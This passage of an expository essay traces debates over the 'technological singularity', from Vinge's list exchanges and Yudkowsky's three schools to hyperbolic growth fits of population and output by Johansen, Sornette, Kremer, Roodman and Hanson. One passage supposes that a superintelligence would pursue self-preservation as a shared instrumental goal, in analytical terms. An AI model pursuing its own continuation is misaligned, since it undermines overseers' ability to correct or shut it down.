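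Vinge added that the two points did not specify what the world would be like afterwards, and that he enjoyed speculating about it although he had no business doing so. He thought the most likely outcome was a very fast takeoff from a system of many small, widely distributed programs. The second most likely, in his view, was no singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of large software.

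Hanson had hoped for a claim he could test, and he first read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century with little effect on economic growth. Hal Finney replied that computers might matter only once their total power rivalled that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even then an economy growing at the pace of computing power would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

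After Vinge restated his view, Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast the changes would follow, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them.

This was a fair complaint about growth, since neither point implies any particular rate. But Vinge's second point was not about rates. Damien Sullivan illustrated the difference in the same discussion by imagining people dissolving into a soup of linked thinking abilities, about which no science fiction writer could tell a story, "while an economist was observing nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Vinge's second point lacked a measure of understanding, so nobody could say whether it had come true. Sullivan thought that in one sense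 it already had, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and the firms that build such things have superhuman abilities, though not superhuman minds.

### Whether insects can predict people

Vinge argues by analogy that people would understand superhuman minds no better than animals understand people. Finney (1998) took the analogy more literally than its supporters did. He wrote that insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world. He therefore thought the fair test was whether that model predicts people in the same terms it uses for everything else.

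Insects do reasonably well by that test. A butterfly treats anything large as a possible threat, and some people who approach butterflies do want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people without any idea of what people are thinking. Finney concluded that even if we are like ants compared with future minds, we might still draw some simple, correct conclusions about their behaviour.

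The argument refutes "completely unknowable", but it offers limited reassurance. The butterfly's rule covers a hand or a net, but not insecticide or a decision to build a car park on the meadow, which matter more to butterflies. Natural selection also had a very long time to fit the instincts of lice to human bodies, whereas people would meet superhuman minds with no such history. Finney's simple conclusions may therefore hold for routine behaviour but fail for the rare actions with the largest effects.

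Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, objected that the limit would keep moving, because people would see further ahead as they became more intelligent and so would never reach the singularity. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would experience something more like a horizon. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the gap between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being, and because he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. A child develops from an embryo of four cells, but it would be odd to call the child an embryo that can see further. On this view, people whose minds stay as they are face a limit of prediction that someone whose mind grows may never reach.

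### Popper's argument and the moving horizon

The philosopher Karl Popper had already given a reason why long-range forecasts fail that doesn't involve superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, and that nobody can therefore predict the future course of history. The argument depends most on the second step. Anyone who could describe next century's discoveries in full would have made them already. Popper thought the same was true of a calculating machine, since no predictor can obtain its own future results before working them out.

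Many forecasts are compatible with the argument. Popper himself exempted conditional ones, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen if a price rises. The argument also concerns the content of discoveries rather than their pace. For example, Moore's law, in the two-year form Gordon Moore gave it in 1975, held up well for decades, although nobody at the time could have described how engineers would sustain it.

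Popper's argument applies to 1450 as much as to 2045, so by itself it can't explain why foresight should fail at one particular point. Suppose, as a simple model, that a forecast is useful until ten major discoveries have upset it. At one discovery a year it lasts ten years, and at a thousand a year less than four days. If the pace of discovery grows exponentially, the useful life of a forecast keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Forecasters can therefore see past any date once they are close enough to it, as in Lorrey's moving horizon.

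The result changes if the pace is hyperbolic, for example 10/(T − t) discoveries a year, where t is the present year and T the date of the blow-up. Ten discoveries always take 63% of the time left before T. A forecast made 100 years before T is useful for 63 years, and one made a year before T for about seven and a half months. No forecast stays useful until T, however late someone makes it. A blow-up in discoveries would therefore produce the "opaque wall across the future" that Vinge said science fiction writers had begun to feel. Since Vinge did not claim a blow-up, he needed a separate argument that greater minds are unpredictable.

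### Foreseeing the win without the moves

Yudkowsky stated the strongest version of that argument in his 2007 post and attributed it to the "event horizon" school. A person would have to play chess at least as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to know exactly where it will move. By the same reasoning, a person would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, so the future after its creation is completely unpredictable.

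The first sentence is roughly true, but the conclusion does not follow, as Yudkowsky explained in blog essays in 2008. A weak player facing Kasparov cannot foresee his moves but can be almost certain that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict which turns the friend will take, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

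In chess, the result of a game against a much stronger player can be predictable even when that player's moves are not. The Elo system, which chess federations use, converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24 with a gap of 200 points, 0.09 with 400 and 0.01 with 800, so the result becomes easier to predict as the gap grows. But a spectator with a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would guess all of them in a 40-move game only about once in 12 billion billion games.

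"Unpredictable" can thus refer to an event's date, the actions that make it up, or its outcome, and a forecaster may know any one of these without the others.

| What is unknown | Chess against a far stronger player | A superhuman mind |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The game may last 20 moves or 60 | Vinge gave a range, 2005 to 2030 |
| Actions | Unpredictable in detail | Unpredictable in detail |
| Outcome | Almost certain | Depends on its goals and on what is possible |

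The chess analogy doesn't fit the last row, because everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win and the rules define winning. If the friend driving the car kept the destination secret, the passenger could predict neither the turns nor where the trip would end. A superhuman mind with unknown goals would be like that driver. So, for outcomes, the unpredictability that Vinge attributed to intelligence comes mostly from ignorance about goals.

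Some forecasts are possible despite this ignorance. Even a superintelligence could not force a win at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent, or send a signal faster than light if physics is right about that limit. Other forecasts rely on goals that very different minds would share. Self-preservation is one candidate, because a mind is more likely to achieve most goals if it continues to exist. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in Hanson's symposium, thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light.

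Mitchell Porter closed the selected posts with a joke mocking all such predictions. He claimed to have discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and tossing a coin. According to the coin tosses, among other things, a superintelligence would be incomprehensible and would not expand in all directions.

Porter's coin is also a usable standard. Suppose forecasters write down twenty yes-or-no predictions about the world after superhuman AI, each of which seems about as likely as not to people who have no theory. Coin flips would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. If the forecasters did that well, it would count against Vinge's claim. If they did no better than chance, the claim would have some support. The predictions need to be this uncertain because forecasters could otherwise pass by predicting, for example, that energy will still be conserved.

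### How later writers sorted the meanings

By 2005 the word covered all of these ideas, and several writers tried to sort them out. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote explicitly that growth rates stay finite and that the mathematics contains no rupture, though the change looks like one to people with present-day minds. Like Vinge, he compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, but he concluded that people can reason about the world after the singularity, just as physicists reason about the inside of black holes without having been there.

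A smooth curve has no special date, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. If machine capability doubled every year, a threshold of a million times would have put the date at 2035. Vinge instead tied the singularity to an event, the first appearance of a particular kind of mind.

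Yudkowsky's 2007 post separates a modest "core" claim from a "strong" claim in each of his three schools. The core claims, which support one another, are that technological change accelerates itself, that minds above the human level would make the future stranger than fiction, and that minds improving minds create a feedback loop. The strong claims conflict. The accelerating-change school holds that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict anything after superhuman minds appear. The intelligence-explosion school says that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the old curves no longer apply.

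Anyone who extends Moore's law past superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 therefore contradicts both of the other schools, as Yudkowsky charged. The charge is weaker against someone who uses a smooth curve only to estimate when superhuman AI will arrive, because one can know the date without knowing the outcome. Vinge did this when he based his range of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The other conflict, between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, matters in practice because if the outcome were completely unpredictable, there would be no point in trying to design a superhuman AI so that it turned out well.

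Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity" in a 2010 paper. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers himself used, a singularity is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Ulam's sentence is closest to the loose sense. Vinge's two points don't exactly fit any of the three, because they require a superhuman mind but don't require it to build better minds.

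Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, required a technological singularity to involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but allowed the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. Like Vinge, he explained it with a black hole. He used the singularity at the centre to illustrate how measures lose their meaning, and the horizon to illustrate how people cannot see past a point of no return.

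Eden uses IQ as an example of a measure that loses its meaning, and it shows that a scale can fail without any infinity. An IQ score is a person's rank in the population, converted to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of eight billion people would score about 195. The scale can't measure how much better a machine is than that person, because there are no further ranks to assign. This limit comes from how psychologists built the scale, and it would apply even to a machine only slightly better than the best person.

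The definitions disagree about quite simple cases. None of the three events below would count in Chalmers's strict sense.

| Event | Vinge (1998) | Chalmers, loose | Chalmers, moderate | Eden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People invent things ever faster, with unforeseeable results | No | Yes | No | No |
| One machine surpasses people and baffles them, but never builds a better one | Yes | No | No | No |
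| Machines build better machines up to some finite limit, and forecasters foresee the results | No | No | Yes | Depends on what "discontinuity" means |

Eden also found that writers used "singularity" for two scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which people do so by merging with technology. Writers often describe the first as leading to extinction and the second as ending disease and ageing. Vinge had treated them as two ways of reaching the same event. He thought that enhancing people was probably easier, but was not convinced that it was safer, since it would start from minds shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

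Of the dissenters, Eden took the physicist Eric Chaisson most seriously. Chaisson measures the complexity of galaxies, living things and machines by the energy that flows through each gram of them. He accepts that change is accelerating and that minds beyond ours may come next, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones in the history of the universe. The future he describes does not count as a singularity under Eden's formula, even if it includes the machines that singularity proponents expect.

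## The proposal to call it a phase change, 2001 to 2014

Von Foerster and his colleagues had presented the infinity in their population curve as a doomsday. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found a similar infinity and interpreted it as a sign of a phase change. They dated the infinity to 2052, give or take ten years, and thought humanity had quite possibly already entered the transition.

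### A critical date of 2052

They used United Nations estimates of world population from year 0 to 1998, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the same period, and six stock market indices. The longest index, the Dow Jones, went back to 1790, although its values before 1896 were reconstructed later. All of these series curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means they grew faster than exponentially.

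Johansen and Sornette could not determine the date T by fitting a plain blow-up curve, B/(T − t)^k, because very different values of T matched the data almost equally well. The best fits gave 2078 for population, and 2067 and 2068 for the two longest stock indices.

For output and share prices, they fitted the curve to the logarithm of the series. The exponent k was near 1 for most of the indices, so, apart from constants, the logarithm grew like 1/(T − t) and the index like exp(1/(T − t)). That function has an essential singularity at T, so this is a rare forecast that matches Ulam's phrase literally.

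To narrow down the date, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations:

x = A + (T − t)^(−k) · [B + C·cos(ω·log(T − t) + φ)]

The cosine repeats at equal steps in the logarithm of the time left, so physicists call the oscillations log-periodic. With their value for population, ω = 6.3, each swing is 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If one crest comes 1,000 years before T, the next ones come 369, 136, 50 and 19 years before it. Similar patterns appear in materials about to break. Sornette and Cauwels write that they can also arise in financial markets, when trend followers push a price past its value and bargain hunters pull it back.

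Adding the oscillations to the population fit cut its reported error to about a quarter and moved the date from 2078 to 2056. A more elaborate fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette took this agreement as a sign that population and the economy drive each other. In their equations, technology and capital can blow up together even if neither would do so alone. Suppose technology A grows at a rate proportional to A^0.6·K^0.6, where K is capital. If capital stays fixed, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. But if technology also raises output and people invest part of that output in new capital, both reach infinity on the same date.

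But population growth had peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and had slowed ever since. Johansen and Sornette replied that friction and finite size always smooth out a singularity in a real system. In the ideal equations, a coin spinning on a table completes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but air and contact with the table stop a real coin slightly early. The growth rate had peaked about 80 years before the critical date, a gap of only 4% of the period the data cover, so they read the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun.

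This defence makes the theory hard to refute, because slower growth supports it just as faster growth would have. It also stretches the idea of rounding. The coin follows its equations until just before it stops, but the population is already far from its fit. For late 2026, the fit without its oscillations gives roughly 14 billion people and growth of nearly 5% a year, while the actual figures are about 8.3 billion and less than 1%.

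### How the date moves

Johansen and Sornette tested their population fit by leaving out some of the data. Removing the earliest points hardly mattered, and gave dates from 2053 to 2059. Changing where the data end mattered much more:

| Data end in | Fitted critical date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

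Adding thirty more years of data moved the date 28 years later. Someone repeating the fit each decade would always have found the transition half a century or more away, because the slowdown makes the fitted date later without making the curve appear to fail. Adding a single figure, the six billionth person in October 1999, moved the date by six years.

The "± 10" is therefore roughly the spread of seven fits to overlapping data, from 2043 to 2062, rather than a margin of error in the usual sense. It leaves out the eighth fit, which gave 2034.

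The population formula has seven adjustable constants, and the main data set had only 18 points, covering about three and a half swings. Each extra constant makes a close fit less impressive. Johansen and Sornette counted only the date, the exponent and the frequency as important, partly because the best values of A, B and C follow from the others, but those values still come from the data. They also acknowledged that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so a smooth pattern in them may partly reflect those models.

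Population figures from the early centuries hardly constrain the curve. With the published, rounded constants, it gives about 40 million people in year 0, whereas Johansen and Sornette quote 300 million. An error of 260 million counts no more in year 0 than in 1998, so the fit depends mostly on the last two centuries.

For the Dow Jones, the formula has nine constants. Johansen and Sornette rejected most of the fits because their constants fell outside ranges chosen partly from earlier work on crashes. The five they kept gave dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The errors of the best two fits, 2053 and 2046, differ by less than one part in ten thousand. The close match with the population date comes from preferring 2053 to 2046.

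The Dow stood at about 11,000 in early 2000, and the chosen fit forecast 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. This implied growth of nearly 7% a year at first and more than 16% a year at the end. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, having grown about 5.5% a year since 2000. It reached the forecast levels for 2018–2020 only a few years late, but without the acceleration that would point to a singularity. Johansen and Sornette had advised taking extrapolations close to the critical date with a "hand-full of salt".

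*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* concludes that it is almost impossible to get a reliable date from such fits. It also warns against being impressed when an estimated date falls close to a real event. One estimate put a singularity in output per person at 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and the paper regards the match as a coincidence.

### What an infinity in a model signals

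Even a perfect fit would leave open what the infinity means. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Hut (2017) argued that an infinity means only that the model is wrong, which is a hint that there are new laws to be found. His example was an early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. A circling charge radiates energy, so the electron should spiral inwards. For hydrogen, the cube of its distance from the nucleus falls at a constant rate and reaches zero after about 16 trillionths of a second, when the attraction becomes infinite. Physicists concluded that they needed a new theory, not that atoms end in singularities, and over the next few decades they developed quantum mechanics.

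Sornette and Cauwels thought a finite-time singularity in a model was useful because it shows when the present regime has to end. They complained that economists automatically discard such models because they want a model to have a solution at every date. Their best evidence is a warning from June 2005 that the American housing market would change radically by mid-2006, and house prices did peak early in 2006.

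The dripping tap and the atom show how both views can be right. The equations for the neck of a drop work until very shortly before the neck breaks, and a real event happens at the predicted time. The classical model of the atom is wrong from the start, and a real hydrogen atom does nothing special at the predicted time of 16 trillionths of a second. The two cases differ in how well the model works shortly before the predicted time, so a forecaster cannot tell them apart from the infinity alone.

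Sornette's argument therefore gives a deadline at most. If a real feedback would lead to an infinity on some date, it has to stop or weaken by then. It may do so much earlier and without upheaval, as it did for population when parents began to have fewer children.

A deadline also doesn't describe what comes afterwards. Johansen and Sornette offered three possible futures: a severe recession as humanity exhausts the Earth, a balanced society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the colonization of other planets, leading to another singularity centuries later. Their curve doesn't indicate which is most likely. Similarly, Sornette and Cauwels found that housing prices accelerated rapidly before downturns that began in 1979, 1989 and 2006, but only the last set off a global financial crisis.

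A model can predict what comes next only if it includes the limits that end the old regime. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population and technology speed each other's growth while using up resources. Growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run short, population levels off and probably falls. If recycling begins in time, hyperbolic growth continues until another limit stops it. If population becomes very large while resources remain, growth becomes a double exponential. These outcomes can follow almost identical histories because the terms that distinguish them are negligible until a limit is close.

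Sandberg lists Sornette's idea under "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings larger gains but also instability, and eventually a crisis. Sandberg reserves "phase transition" for a shift to a new form of organization. Calling the singularity a phase change means claiming that the old regime ends, as it does in a crisis, and also that a new regime with its own regularities replaces it.

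### The exchange on Templeton's blog

A reader of Brad Templeton's blog made that stronger claim in September 2004, without giving a curve or a date. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Templeton had objected that the path through Vinge's singularity is continuous. A being without language, for example, could never grasp poetry, however long it was explained, yet nobody can name the second when language capable of Shakespeare appeared. He suggested the image of a blind corner, a sharp but not impossibly sharp turn that people cannot see around until they reach it.

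Brian Atkins replied that Templeton assumed a slow change. In a "hard takeoff", a machine would improve itself so quickly that people could later point to "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". Atkins thought the word would then come very close to its mathematical roots.

Brian Hurt commented half an hour later and proposed "technological phase change". He doubted that progress could become infinite, given the speed of light and the limits on storing information. He wrote that ice follows predictable rules until it melts, and nobody can extrapolate the rules for water from the rules for ice. The change need not be instantaneous, since part of the ice can melt while the rest stays frozen.

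Hurt's example also deals with Templeton's objection. A 10-watt heater takes about 56 minutes to melt 100 grams of ice already at 0 °C. The amount of ice falls smoothly, and there is no moment when all of it turns to water at once. The singularity appears in a plot of density against temperature, not in a plot of the amount of ice against time. Templeton's continuous history is therefore compatible with a first-order phase change, provided that something other than the passage of time drives the change.

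Atkins's 75.8 hours would measure only how fast the change happened. A more powerful heater melts ice sooner but doesn't make the transition any more singular. How abrupt a change seems also depends on the observer. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, 75.8 hours would contain more than 8,600 years of thought, and the takeoff might look gradual.

### What a theory of molecules can predict

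Hurt was right that measurements of ice alone do not reveal the rules for water. Physicists can still calculate where one gives way to the other. Turning a mole of ice (18 grams) into water takes 6,010 joules of energy, which favours ice. The molecules in the liquid are more disordered, which favours water, and this advantage grows by 22 joules for each degree above absolute zero. The two balance at

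6,010 / 22 = 273 degrees above absolute zero

which is 0 °C. Both numbers compare ice with water, so someone who had studied only ice would lack half the calculation. They could get the missing half from a sufficiently good theory of how water molecules attract one another.

Theory can even predict a phase that nobody has seen. In 1925 Albert Einstein worked out that the atoms of a sufficiently cold gas should gather in a single quantum state. Extrapolating from ordinary gases would not have suggested this behaviour, and nobody produced such a gas until 1995, when physicists made one from rubidium atoms. People who understand a system's parts and how they interact can therefore sometimes predict a phase change that extending a trend would miss.

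That helps forecasters of technology little, because they have no theory of societies as reliable as quantum mechanics. Hurt's comparison is also too mild. Melting rearranges molecules without changing them or the forces between them, so what physicists learn about molecules in ice remains true in water. But machine minds would be a new kind of part in a society, and even a very good theory of how people behave might not apply to them.

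Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, expected a deeper break of this kind. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* cites the 2052 date among others and describes a new phase "where wholly different laws apply". He compared this to the step from single cells to animals and plants, and thought people and their technology would form a "global brain". He also offered his own explanation for the slowdown in population growth. As life became safer, parents had fewer children and invested more in each, so the feedback moved from the number of people to their health, education and capacity to invent. This is plausible, but he acknowledged that such "human potential" may be difficult to quantify. Censuses showed that the population curve had failed, but there are no comparable data to test his version.

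### Cities and repeated resets

Johansen and Sornette believed that no invention of the familiar kind could prevent the transition, because invention helped drive growth towards it. In contrast, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) argued in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* that major innovations can repeatedly postpone a blow-up.

They began by comparing cities of different sizes. Wages, output, patents, crime and disease rise faster than population, while road surface and the number of petrol stations rise more slowly. A typical exponent for the first group is about 1.15, so a city with twice as many people has about 2.2 times the output, or 11% more per person. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* notes that people in larger cities also walk faster.

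Bettencourt and colleagues turned this into a growth law by assuming that a city uses what it produces partly for upkeep and partly for growth. In simplified form it is

dN/dt = a·N^(1+e) − b·N

where N is population, a sets the pace of growth, b is the cost of upkeep and e is the excess of the exponent over 1, here 0.15. If e is negative, as it is when growth depends on savings from sharing infrastructure, the city levels off. If e is positive and the city is large enough to cover its upkeep, population reaches infinity on a finite date. No city can obtain the resources for that, so it stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation changes the constants first. The city then starts on a new curve with a later blow-up, and needs another innovation before that date arrives.

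How long an innovation delays the blow-up depends on how fast the city grows afterward. If the city is growing at a rate g, the time left before the blow-up is at most 1/(e·g). With e = 0.15, that is 333 years at 2% a year and 167 years at 4%. An innovation that leaves e unchanged can therefore guarantee a long delay only if growth restarts at a lower rate. On this account, the growth rate would rise during each cycle and drop at the reset.

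Bettencourt and colleagues added that the innovations must come faster and faster, because a city reaches its next crisis sooner as it grows. If the first cycle lasts 100 years and each later one lasts 70% as long as the one before, the cycles last 100, 70, 49, 34 years and so on, and infinitely many fit into about 333 years. Population stays finite at every reset, but the number of major innovations needed per century blows up. If each innovation instead delayed the next crisis by 100 years, growth could continue indefinitely.

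The exponent is open to question because it comes from comparing many cities at one time, while the growth law follows a single city over many years. A large city may be productive because of advantages that a small city would not gain by growing. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* treats the exponent across cities and the exponent for one city over time as separate quantities, and examines when they agree. The time to the blow-up is inversely proportional to e, the exponent's excess over 1, so halving e from 0.15 to 0.075 doubles the maximum time left.

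The supply of innovations may also have a threshold. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models inventions as combinations of earlier ones, which become less useful with age. When old inventions remain available for new combinations, the number of inventions can reach infinity in a finite time, but only under some conditions. In models like this, a "phase" means a range of conditions that produces one kind of growth, and a society could cross from one phase to another without any quantity becoming infinite.

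## One accelerating curve or a series of phases: the long-run growth data

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued that a literal singularity would have almost no precedent. He wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows superexponentially, and that ordinary superexponential growth would not produce an infinity anyway. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that human population had grown superexponentially. Its annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and 1%, so its doubling time fell from 69,000 years to 70. He did not expect growth rates to rise forever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if they rose very much further, and he asked whether there was room for 10% or 100% a year.

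The record supports Christiano, but his four growth rates fit two different histories. The first is a curve heading for a blow-up, in which a single feedback has operated since the Stone Age and growth has sped up steadily as the economy got larger. The second is a series of phases, in which growth stayed at one slow rate for ages, jumped when people took up farming, and jumped again with industry.

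### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave the single curve a mechanism. Suppose output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land:

output = A·P^α

where α is less than 1, because each extra person has less land to work with. Before modern times, Kremer assumed, better technology did not make people richer for long. They had more surviving children until income per person fell back to subsistence. Population therefore rises with technology, in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, a 10% improvement in technology ends up supporting 33% more people.

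The last step assumes that everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The growth rate of population is therefore also proportional to population. This is the growth law with e = 1, which ends in a blow-up.

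Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He related the growth rate between each estimate and the next to the population at the start of that interval, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). For the data up to 1960, the estimate of e was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. At that value, doubling the population would multiply its growth rate by about 2.3.

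That regression covers a single case, the whole world, so Kremer also compared regions that had developed separately. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them. Around 1500 the Old World had nearly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The Old World was thus some thirteen times as densely populated as the Americas, with about twice as much land. Tasmania's technology was simpler than Australia's, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

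The ranking is what Kremer's mechanism predicts, but there are only five regions and they differed in more than size. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* sets Kremer's account beside Jared Diamond's, in which Eurasia got its head start partly because farming began first in the Fertile Crescent. The comparison also tests the mechanism, not the shape of the curve. Large populations could have produced more ideas even if e were 0.3, or if the effect only mattered once people lived in cities.

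### Histories with chance in them

David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a version of the curve with chance in it. He used world output instead of population, starting in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on the equivalent of 400 dollars a year each. In the notation of the growth law, his growth rate is roughly

a·x^e + d + a random shock

where x is output and d is a steady gain or loss, such as the wearing out of tools. The shocks arrive at every moment and feed into later growth, so an early stroke of luck can bring the take-off forward by thousands of years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account, he ran twenty alternative histories from the same start. One of them exploded before 3000 BC, and others had not done so by AD 5000.

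Roodman's estimate of e is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from 10,000 BC, the median date of the blow-up is 1527. Starting from the actual output of 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make the infinity possible but not certain, but the chance of avoiding it was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That calculation assumes the equation is right, so the result is very weak evidence about the world.

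Roodman also tested the model. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted it to earlier data only and checked where the next figure fell in the range of forecasts. If the model were correct, the figures would be spread evenly across that range. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 all fell in the top tenth, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening by luck for three given dates. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low in their ranges. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

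The gap has widened since. The smooth line he drew through the data passes 500 trillion dollars in 2037. For 2026, it gives about 133 trillion, growing by 8.5% a year. Actual output in the same units is nearer 90 trillion, growing by about 3% a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

Roodman reads the fit as evidence that the world economy is unstable, and does not expect an infinity. His simulations with several inputs (people, capital, skills and technology) support that reading, at least for the models. Two runs started on one of Maxwell's ridges, differing by a third of a percent in their initial stocks of everything except people. One economy took off around 1800, and the other sank into permanent poverty. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the take-off turned into a collapse.

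*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) makes the bolder claim that the Industrial Revolution did not change the single curve. If growth is hyperbolic, the reciprocal of output falls along a straight line, and the reciprocals of world output do lie close to such a line from AD 1000 to 1955, after which growth is slower. But the chart is a weak test of what happened around 1820, because output in AD 1000 was so small that its reciprocal is huge, and everything after 1820 is squeezed into the bottom sixth of the chart. Roodman's percentiles, which are based on comparing each date with its own forecast, do show a break around 1820.

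One unchanging process can produce a sudden take-off, so a take-off does not prove that a new phase has begun. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) models people making new goods by combining existing ones at random. If no good ever disappears, the number of goods stays low for a very long time and then shoots to infinity. The paper compares this with world output, which was nearly flat until about 1850. It also considers another possible explanation for the same record, in which the rate of invention rose over a century or two for outside reasons.

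### Hanson's three modes

Robin Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of world output with a few exponentials added together. He identified three modes of growth: foraging, farming and industry. In round numbers, with the post-war rate for industry that Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* reprints from a press article, they look like this:

| Mode | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
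|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |
| A fourth mode, if the step is as large as one of these | 20 to 90 days | 60 to 280 times |

Each earlier growth mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one began. Roodman's series rises about a hundredfold from 1820 to 2019, so one or two more doublings would bring the industrial mode to a similar multiple. Hanson took this pattern as weak evidence that a new mode could appear within a century. He was right to be cautious, because the forecast extrapolates from two transitions.

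In a sum of exponentials, each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. Suppose farming output doubles every 900 years and industrial output every 15. When industry is 1% of the total, the whole economy grows by 0.12% a year. When industry is 10%, growth is 0.5%, and when it is half, growth is 2.4%. Industry takes about a century to go from 1% to half. This resembles melting, where ice and water coexist and only their proportions change, but it has no threshold like a melting point. The sum doesn't determine when a new mode begins, and Roodman objects that, taken literally, it implies the seeds of industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago.

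A series of growth modes doesn't rule out a blow-up. If each mode lasts eight doublings and the economy doubles a hundred times faster in each mode than in the last, then 120 years of industry would be followed by a mode lasting 1.2 years, then one lasting four days, and infinitely many modes would fit into a little over 121 years. Roodman makes the same point about Hanson's extrapolation.

### Inside the farming era

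The two accounts differ most clearly on the millennia between the first farms and the first factories. In the single-curve account, growth sped up throughout because the population kept growing. In Hanson's, the growth rate stayed roughly constant until industry began to matter.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) checks this and finds the early data too poor to support the curve. Most of the population figures are informed guesses. A rough calculation of how much depends on them combines Roodman's figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC with each of two widely used pairs of estimates for AD 1 and 1500. One pair comes from the atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the other from the United Nations.

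| Estimates for AD 1 and 1500 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 | Value of e that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 and 425 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.038% | 0.061% | 0.2 |
| 300 and 500 million (United Nations) | 0.043% | 0.034% | −0.1 |

Growth sped up with the first pair and slowed down with the second. The two values of e lie on either side of zero, so the data don't show whether the curve blows up. Neither value is close to Kremer's, which is 1. With that value, a population that took 10,000 years to reach 170 million would have reached 425 million only 145 years later.

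Garfinkel ran a regression on the population data up to 1700 and got an interval for e of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 and includes 0. He put little weight on the result because it is only as reliable as the population data. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on whether e is 1, when any value above 0 leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

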